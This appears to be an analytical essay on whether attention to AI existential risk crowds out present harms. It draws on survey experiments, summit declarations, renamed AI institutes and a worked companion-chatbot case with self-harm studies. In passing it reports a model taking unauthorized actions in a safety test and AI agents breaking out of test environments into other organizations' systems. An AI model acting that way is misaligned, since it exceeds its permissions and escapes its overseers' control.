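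Following the same people over time would help show how much their forecasts of AI progress affect their views of risk. The LEAP panel has started to do this, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the institute's first repeat of a question from 2025. If panelists who come to expect faster progress also become more worried, their forecasts probably explain some of that worry. If their risk estimates stay fixed while their forecasts change, the reasons they give for those estimates are probably not the main ones.

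## Whether one frame crowds out the others

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to harms AI already causes. Andrew Ng made one version of this claim when he complained that talk of aligning AGI distracts from lost jobs. His complaint could be right whether or not AI threatens human survival.

The hypothesis can apply to individuals or to institutions. A newspaper reader who starts to worry about extinction might care less about biased hiring software. A government that works on extinction risk might have fewer officials left to deal with that software, even if every voter cares about both.

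Critics don't always make clear whether they mean the attention of the public or of policymakers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from the media. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told El País in 2024 that concentrating on existential threats takes the focus away from more important things, which could apply to either group. Other critics clearly mean institutions. Nature objected in a 2023 editorial that doomsday talk lets a few technology executives dominate the debate over regulation. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in a 2024 blog post that companies use such talk to deflect pressure over harms they cause now. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also complained about speculative predictions, so the hypothesis has support inside the industry that supposedly benefits from the distraction.

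Saying that present harms matter more than existential risk is different from saying that concern about existential risk draws attention away from them. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the case for existential risk "speculative ideology" and demands immediate action on job losses, bias and concentrated computing power. Someone could accept that ranking and still find that worrying about extinction doesn't reduce attention to those problems.

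### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether one frame crowds out the others in individual people's minds. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would not vary with the topic.

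Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The main questions were whether AI can cause each outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed ratings of immediate harms. A negative number would support the distraction hypothesis.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
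|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce three or four apparent effects by chance (69 × 0.05 = 3.45).

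The result for impact in Study 2 comes closest to supporting distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The adjusted p-value missed the 5% threshold by only 0.001, which is too little to justify dismissing the result. A better reason to doubt it is that it did not recur in Study 3. The unadjusted p-value there was 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.18 to +0.40. That interval excludes a fall as large as 0.42. However, Study 3 had no British participants, and people rated every statement about immediate harms, whereas in Study 2 they rated one chosen at random.

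The existential headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3, and both results held after the adjustment. These changes were modest, though, and a stronger message might also do more to displace other worries. In Study 3, every group still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Participants also rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took human extinction literally.

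A rating scale also lets people give high scores to everything, whereas someone with an hour to spend on a campaign has to choose. Hoes is more careful than the paper's title, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far when it cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", because reading five headlines once can't show the effect of years of news coverage.

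### Campaign messages and a public lecture

Later studies measured a related question, how persuasive warnings about extinction are. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst overall. The abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme in every demographic group, but the results place it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

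Trippenbach and colleagues are advocates who work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They write as people already alarmed by existential risk and want to build public demand for regulation. Their method could not have detected whether one frame distracts people from others, because choosing one message always meant rejecting others.

Their advice suggests that fear of extinction could draw attention to present harms rather than away from them, because people who fear extinction might campaign about jobs and children to win support. But they would be choosing which harms to discuss based on which ones win support. Messages about inequality also did poorly, so such a campaign could still neglect the discrimination that many AI ethics researchers put first.

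Trippenbach and colleagues also report that few people searched online for "AI extinction", even after the prominent warnings of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news stories in August 2025 linked chatbots to suicides. Extinction risk may never have drawn enough public attention to take much away from other subjects.

A lecture can change people's minds more than a headline can, at least among those who choose to attend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Among the 89 people who answered before and after the talk, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of those who knew only a little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and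 none lowered them.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the talk and co-authored the study. The study had no comparison group, and people who had just heard the talk may have felt pressure to agree with it. The survey did not ask about bias, jobs or any other present harm. A future version could easily add such questions to test whether an hour of argument, rather than five headlines, distracts people from those harms.

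### Do agendas have less room than minds?

Experiments like these can't settle whether one frame crowds out others within institutions. A person can worry more about every risk at once, but an institute with 100 staff that assigns 80 to cyberattacks has only 20 left for discrimination and other risks. But institutions can grow, and alarm about one danger of AI may bring in money and staff for work on others.

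Swoboda and colleagues tried to make the institutional argument precise. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects: it attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. For each effect, they ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

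Swoboda and colleagues find most of the links weak in the argument that worry about catastrophic AI risk distracts from present harms, and they conclude that the claim is "largely unsupported". Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success probably explains both the investment and the worry. California's governor signed several laws on deepfakes, a present harm, and vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic harm. Companies also respond to present harms that could damage their brands. Google took its Gemini model's image generator offline after it produced biased pictures that the company's chief executive called unacceptable. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased text from training data may help with present harms but do nothing about a loss of control.

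Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who looked for signs that present harms were getting less attention as concern about extinction grew. By their account, Grunewald found that Google searches about AI ethics and related harms had held steady or increased, and that AI ethics organizations were still receiving grants.

This is evidence against a collapse in attention, but it can't show what would have happened without the talk of extinction. If overall interest in AI had grown tenfold while interest in AI ethics only doubled, ethics would have gained searches while its share fell by 80%. The California example has the same limitation, since legislators might have passed more laws on present harms if they had not spent months on SB 1047. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter.

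Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) reach the opposite conclusion in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*. They reviewed 167 papers and identified 14 categories of risk and harm, from discrimination to environmental damage. They argue that two international efforts to agree on rules for AI, the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, prioritized speculative catastrophes and left a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

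The review shows how much an international agenda could cover, but not what the agendas included, because Domínguez Hernández and colleagues coded academic papers rather than the summit's documents or meetings. The official texts can show whether the agendas left out topics identified in the review. An omission would not show that attention to existential risk caused it, since diplomats might have ignored discrimination anyway.

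### From Bletchley to Delhi

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). They listed fairness, bias mitigation and privacy among the issues they considered critically important and urgent. They also warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models.

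The countries then welcomed work already under way in other international bodies on bias and similar issues, but set out a new joint agenda that dealt only with frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) likewise gives the summit's purpose as identifying next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues are therefore right about the emphasis, although the countries also acknowledged documented harms. Swoboda and colleagues offer an innocent explanation, that international meetings naturally take up global dangers, just as climate summits discuss global warming more than local air pollution.

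After a second meeting in Seoul, France hosted an "AI Action Summit" in February 2025, with the word "safety" no longer in the title. According to Business Standard (2025), the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI emphasized human rights, ethics, inequality and help for developing countries. Concerns familiar from AI ethics had become more prominent, and frontier AI was no longer the dominant concern. Fifty-eight countries signed the statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

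India hosted the fourth meeting in February 2026, the first in the Global South, as Nolan (2026) notes in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. The meeting was now called the "AI Impact Summit", and its themes included economic growth, access to AI and skills. A revised draft of the declaration, dated February 10 and reproduced in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), does not mention bias or catastrophic harm. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "risk" or "safety". Its section on trustworthy AI refers instead to "security aspects" and industry-led measures.

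The final declaration kept the draft's seven themes. Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports that 86 countries signed it, that it contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI, and that critics considered it too generic to protect the public. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the United States and the United Kingdom both signed this time.

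One concern related to bias remained in a separate voluntary commitment at the Delhi summit. Organizations and governments agreed to develop tests and data for under-represented languages and cultures, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. An AI ethics researcher might describe poor performance in those languages as unequal treatment, but participants in the commitment framed it as a matter of making AI work well for more users.

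### The renamed institutes

Two governments also changed the names and duties of institutes they had created around the time of the Bletchley summit. In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

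In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a release from regulation and censorship. The department said the center would still test models for "demonstrable" risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

The British announcement is the clearest official case of bias being dropped while catastrophic risk was kept. But national security, rather than fear of extinction, displaced bias, and the new list included ordinary crimes such as fraud. The institute has continued to study loss of control through its Alignment Project and tests such as the one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. Bias also remained a concern elsewhere in government. The National Physical Laboratory published its test of police face recognition in the same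 year, so a subject that one institute drops may be another's responsibility.

### What a change of frame can reveal

These changes are useful tests of institutional influence because the institutions' priorities changed faster than the evidence. The British institute, for example, dropped bias as a priority even though face recognition software had not suddenly become fairer. An institution's mandate explains such a change better than new knowledge does.

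If bias and catastrophic risk compete for a fixed amount of space, one should gain when the other loses. This gives a rough test of whether one distracts from the other.

| Change | Bias and unequal treatment | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Urgent, but left mainly to other bodies | Central to the new joint agenda |
| Paris, 2025 | Rights and inequality prominent | No longer the main focus |
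| UK institute, 2025 | Excluded | Kept, mainly as a security problem |
| US institute, 2025 | Not among the priorities named | Narrowed to demonstrable risks |
| Delhi, 2026 | Not named in the draft | Not named in the draft |

The Bletchley and Paris summits fit this prediction, but the Delhi summit does not. Delhi emphasized growth and access over both catastrophe and AI ethics, so AI ethics gained nothing from the reduced attention to catastrophe. Concern about any AI risk may compete more with the wish to adopt AI quickly than with concern about other risks.

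Other explanations are possible for every row. A Conservative government hosted the Bletchley summit and a Labour one renamed the institute, while in the United States Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden. New governments bring in leaders with different values, so a new frame may reflect a substantive difference between politicians as well as an institution's influence on its staff.

Hosts also have their own interests. In *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (CNA, 2026), analysts say that wider adoption concerns India more immediately than existential risk because India is not building the most advanced models. Leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies showed the same priority when they met in New Delhi in September 2026. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, Mithun MK (2026) complains that their declaration treated safety as one item alongside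 access, innovation and growth.

A text that 86 countries can sign is also likely to be vaguer than one negotiated among 28. The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris but signed in Delhi, which would make sense if the drafters had left out whatever either government disliked. The published documents do not show who asked for what.

Events also affect which risks get attention. Outlook India's *Need Greater Inclusion* (2026) reports that by September 2026, world leaders were again calling for stronger oversight of frontier models after AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other organizations' systems. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, used the occasion to ask for a greater role for the Global South. Concerns about frontier models and unequal influence appeared together, as they had in parts of the Bletchley text.

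Declarations and names also don't show how institutions use their staff and money. Records of staff time and spending would be a better test, especially if researchers compared a renamed institute with a similar one that kept its name. Suppose that bias took up 20% of the work at both before the renaming. If the share then fell to 5% at the renamed institute and 15% at the other, the new mandate would account for about 10 percentage points of the fall, provided the two would otherwise have changed alike. To attribute that loss to existential risk, researchers would also have to show that the staff moved to work on extinction rather than fraud, cyberattacks or promoting the industry.

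## One chatbot judged by four communities

An institution's priorities tend to change at the same time as governments, budgets and events, which makes it hard to isolate the influence of a frame. An invented case avoids this problem because all four communities can start with the same facts. Companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend, partner or therapist, are a useful example. Some users of these chatbots have died by suicide, safeguards may work better in some languages than in others, and a company can spend the revenue from them on more powerful AI.

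### What is known about companion chatbots and self-harm

Researchers know more about how chatbots answer people in crisis than about whether chatbots cause deaths. For *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025), one researcher posed as a teenager in crisis with 25 chatbots. Companion chatbots recognized the need for further care in 40% of conversations, compared with 90% for general assistants. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behavior, simulated over 50,000 conversations and found that leading models had become far less likely to encourage suicide explicitly, though most still helped too readily with farewell notes, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). In a survey of 3,466 US adolescents, described in the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, 14.7% reported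 that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. But *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) found no research that had followed young people over time to see whether chatbots changed their risk of suicide. It describes a 14-year-old who died in 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot that discussed suicide at length and never encouraged him to speak to his family or a professional. The case suggests how a chatbot could contribute to a death, but it can't show how many deaths chatbots cause.

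Character.AI, a companion service that former Google researchers founded in 2021, faces lawsuits alleging that its chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). In 2025, the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, which it blamed on high development costs. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C., then objected to a sale that would include the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. In *Character.ai Announces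 Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, at over $32 million, and said that no accounts belonging to users under 18 would transfer. Disney would pay $20 million, mainly to license some of the company's technology. A court was due to consider both deals on December 7 and 8.

### The invented facts

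Every figure in this list is invented:

- A companion chatbot has 2 million users.
- It causes one excess death per 100,000 users a year, meaning a death that would not otherwise have happened.
- It misses 8% of crisis messages in English and 20% in Spanish.
- Its revenue pays for a more powerful model, which has a 1 in 10 million chance each year of causing human extinction.

Four professionals accept all of these facts. They may disagree only about what follows.

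### Public health: 20 deaths and how to find them

The epidemiologist multiplies the death rate by the number of users:

2,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 20 excess deaths a year

The epidemiologist next looks for exposure to reduce. Parikh and colleagues treat exposure to AI partly as a dose that depends on how intensively and for how long someone uses it, and they count adolescents and people in a mental health crisis among those at greater risk. The epidemiologist might therefore recommend limiting daily use, barring minors from open-ended chat, and removing features that keep distressed people talking.

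Without the invented certainty, these 20 deaths would be hard to detect. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 49,000 people died by suicide in the United States in 2023. That is roughly 15 per 100,000 people, so a group of 2 million would have about 290 suicides a year without the chatbot. That number would typically vary by about 17 (the square root of 290) by chance, nearly as many as the chatbot adds. Even if researchers knew exactly how many suicides to expect without the chatbot, they would need about three years of records to be reasonably confident that it had made a difference.

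In practice, they would not know. The review of adolescent mental health cites a large study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, so heavy users may already have been at higher risk. Much of the evidence on actual harm comes from individual cases. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarizes a review of 36 cases of psychiatric harm, all taken from media reports.

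Parikh and colleagues suggest studying what happens when a platform changes its safety filters or a government changes the rules. Character.AI's 2025 restriction is one such change. If the company's usage records were available, researchers could compare self-harm before and after the restriction among users aged 16 and 17 with self-harm among users aged 18 and 19, whom it did not affect.

### Impact assessment: responsibility and conditions

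The impact assessor accepts the figure of 20 deaths but asks who is responsible for preventing them and whether the product may go ahead. Because death is irreversible, the assessor would rate the effect as highly significant and look for ways to prevent the deaths before recommending approval.

Responsibility is difficult to assign when one company builds its chatbot on another's model. Cantor and colleagues asked five models 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, through the developers' consumer apps and through the direct connection (API) that other companies use to build products. When asked the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous to answer, the models answered directly 4.6% of the time in the apps and 24.8% through the API. The API tests included no extra safety instructions, so many real products probably fall between these figures. An assessor who tested only the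 developer's app could badly underestimate the danger of a companion chatbot built on the same model.

Responsibility can also shift when a company is sold. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", as far as bankruptcy law allows. A buyer might then run the same chatbot without taking on the earlier claims against it. An assessor would therefore want safety conditions to apply to the product, whoever owns it.

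The attorneys general took a similar approach when they told the court it should address the protection of minors and privacy before letting the company sell its data, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*. The court appointed an ombudsman to examine the effects on privacy, and the announced terms exclude minors' accounts. This resembles approval with conditions, although the order of events doesn't show that the objections caused the exclusion.

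For the invented chatbot, the assessor might recommend a launch restricted to adults, a maximum rate of missed crisis messages in each language, and a review after a year. These conditions should depend on how a product behaves rather than how its owner markets it. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, ran 960 simulated conversations with users who were thinking about or planning suicide. They recorded an average of 15.1 harmful behaviors per conversation for Character.AI and Replika, and 5.0 for four general chatbots. But Grok 4.3, one of the general chatbots, averaged 12.0, so a rule covering only companion apps would have left it out.

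Liao and colleagues tested products in the form available to the public between May and July 2026, which makes their results useful to regulators. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behavior, but an OpenAI language model applied them, including to another OpenAI model. Language models can give higher ratings to models from the same company, so small differences between products are less reliable than the large gap between the safest and the most harmful.

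The assessor would probably leave the extinction risk out of the study because the chatbot and the model its revenue funds are separate projects. An official who can refuse permission for the chatbot may have no authority over the model.

### AI ethics: the 12-point gap

The AI ethics researcher starts with the difference between 20% and 8%, because a Spanish speaker in crisis is two and a half times as likely as an English speaker to go unnoticed. How the harm is divided depends on how many people use each language. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a fifth of users write in Spanish and that users send 100,000 crisis messages a year.

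| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis messages | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Missed messages | 6,400 | 4,000 |
| Share of all missed messages | 62% | 38% |
| Deaths per 100,000 users, if deaths follow missed messages | 0.8 | 1.9 |

The average of one death per 100,000 users does not show this difference. The researcher would ask why the company offered its product in Spanish before making it equally safe, and whether any Spanish speakers took part in that decision. Many AI ethics researchers would care about the difference even if nobody died.

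Evidence on real language gaps is limited because nearly all tests of chatbots and suicide risk have been in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards in other languages tended to lag slightly behind those in English, though this varied by type of harm. A 12-point gap on crisis messages may therefore be larger than usual.

A company could miss such a gap by testing only in English. *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) presents a test for emotional-support chatbots in Mexican Spanish and US English. The test includes indirect expressions of distress, such as "ya no le veo sentido" (roughly, "I don't see the point anymore"), and checks whether a chatbot suggests a crisis line suited to the user's country. Translation may not be enough. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (Raihan, Puspo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models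 recognize suicidal thoughts in Spanish social media posts. GPT-4o's best score fell from 0.84 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect, after software translated the posts into English and back.

An auditor would also need to repeat the tests. Chacón Sartori ran the same test five times and found that even the most consistent model's score on one crisis measure ranged from 2 to 10 out of 10. A single run could show a gap that is due to chance or miss a real one.

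### Existential risk: 800 expected deaths

The existential risk analyst multiplies the yearly chance of extinction by the number of people alive:

1/10,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 800 expected deaths a year

This is 40 times the number of deaths the chatbot causes. If the analyst also counts 100 billion future people, the expected loss rises to 10,800 lives. An expected loss is an average over possible outcomes, though, and in almost all of them the chatbot causes 20 deaths that year and the model causes none.

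The ranking depends on the yearly chance of extinction. The two harms are equal when that chance is 2.5 in a billion, which amounts to 20 expected deaths in a population of 8 billion.

| Yearly chance of extinction | Expected deaths from the model | Deaths from the chatbot | Larger harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in a billion (1 in 10 million) | 800 | 20 | Model |
| 2.5 in a billion | 20 | 20 | Equal |
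| 1 in a billion | 8 | 20 | Chatbot |

So an analyst who had overestimated the risk more than 40-fold would have ranked the harms wrongly. Errors that large are easy to imagine, because no test can measure a probability this small. Still, doubts about AI risk in general may not be enough to reverse the ranking. The median skeptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave AI a 0.12% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. Spread evenly over 77 years, that is about 16 in a million a year for all AI systems together. To put the chatbot first, such a skeptic would have to attribute less than about one six-thousandth of that risk to this particular model. That could be reasonable for a model with modest abilities, but much less so for one of the world's most capable.

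Closing the chatbot may not reduce the risk from the model. If investors replaced the lost revenue, closing the chatbot would prevent 20 deaths but leave the 800 expected deaths from the model unchanged. If closing it had a 2.5% chance of stopping the model, and nobody else built a similar one, it would prevent another 20 expected deaths (2.5% of 800), doubling the benefit.

### What still differs when the facts are the same

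Shared facts remove some of the disagreements between the four professionals but not all of them. The table sorts their recommendations.

| Recommendation | Who would make it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Improve crisis detection and test it in both languages | All four | Agreement |
| Give independent investigators access to safety records | All four | Agreement |
| Limit use by minors and heavy users | Epidemiologist | Different remedy |
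| Attach conditions to approval | Impact assessor | Different remedy |
| Publish results by language and let injured users sue | AI ethics researcher | Different remedy |
| Put independent evaluators inside the company that builds the model | Existential risk analyst | Different remedy |
| Stop the model even if the chatbot becomes safe | Existential risk analyst | Conflict over small probabilities |
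| Deal with this year's deaths first | Epidemiologist | Conflict over time horizon |
| Fix Spanish first, even if fixing English would save more lives | AI ethics researcher | Conflict over fairness |

The four remedies are compatible, and a legislature could adopt them all. Each professional recommends what people in their field know how to do, so people in the four fields might seem from their reports to disagree more than they do.

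Everyone accepts the figure of 1 in 10 million, but the conflict over small probabilities remains. The analyst treats 800 expected deaths as worse than 20 near-certain ones. The epidemiologist may refuse to put a statistical average ahead of near-certain deaths, especially when the average comes almost entirely from one extremely unlikely event.

The communities also disagree about timing. If the model takes three years to build, 60 people will die because of the chatbot before the model poses any risk. A health agency that has to justify its budget every year will find those deaths more urgent. Varma notes that Instagram had been out for almost 16 years before there was a prospect of courts holding its owner liable for harming teenagers' mental health, so the agency has reason not to wait. The analyst can reply that it is easier to stop a company before it has built the model than afterward.

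### A remedy all four could support

All four professionals could support independent crisis tests in every language the chatbot offers before each major update, and a regulator that can suspend a product that fails. The epidemiologist would expect fewer deaths and better data, and the assessor would have a condition to enforce. The AI ethics researcher would see whether Spanish speakers were still less safe. The existential risk analyst would expect regulators to gain practice at inspecting AI systems and stopping unsafe ones, though a chatbot is far easier to suspend than a superintelligent system.

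OpenAI has estimated that about one million ChatGPT users a week send messages with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to Northeastern Global News. A crisis-detection system that missed 8% of a group that size would overlook about 80,000 people a week.

Some improvements may be easy to make. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) found that instructions designed for teenage users cut the rate of safety failures in simulated conversations from 43.3% to 24.9%. Chatbots with those instructions still failed to respond to 52% of indirect signs of suicide risk. The tests should therefore include users who never mention suicide directly and conversations in which the warning signs appear gradually.

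They should also measure more than whether the chatbot gives out a hotline number. Zuromski and colleagues, who work for Crisis Text Line, cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. None reported calling a crisis line, even though the chatbots had suggested it, and some found the suggestion distressing. They also note that some chatbots refuse to answer harmless questions about suicide, so a company should not be able to pass by making its chatbot avoid the subject.

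### One budget and three ways to spend it

Now suppose the company has $5 million for safety and can afford only one of three projects. The projects' effects are invented, and the calculation again assumes that deaths fall by the same proportion as missed messages.

| Project | Effect | Expected deaths prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| Improve crisis detection in English | Misses fall from 8% to 4% | 6.2 |
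| Improve crisis detection in Spanish | Misses fall from 20% to 8% | 4.6 |
| Research on controlling the model | Yearly chance of extinction falls by a twentieth | 40 |

The existential risk analyst chooses the research. An epidemiologist who wants to prevent the most deaths from the chatbot chooses to improve it in English, and the AI ethics researcher chooses to improve it in Spanish. The impact assessor could make either improvement a condition of approval, but could not easily require the research while the assessment doesn't cover the model.

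Research that removes a twentieth of the risk prevents fewer expected deaths than the English project if the yearly chance of extinction is below about 15 in a billion. That threshold is higher than the 2.5 in a billion from the comparison of harms. Between the two, the model is the larger danger but spending on the chatbot prevents more expected deaths, so an analyst who compared only the dangers could fund the wrong project.

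The choice between English and Spanish does not depend on extinction. Choosing Spanish protects both groups equally, but about 1.5 more people die each year than with English. Some public health professionals would accept that because their field also tries to narrow gaps in health. Others would not, and they could not learn from more data about the chatbot how many deaths equal protection is worth.
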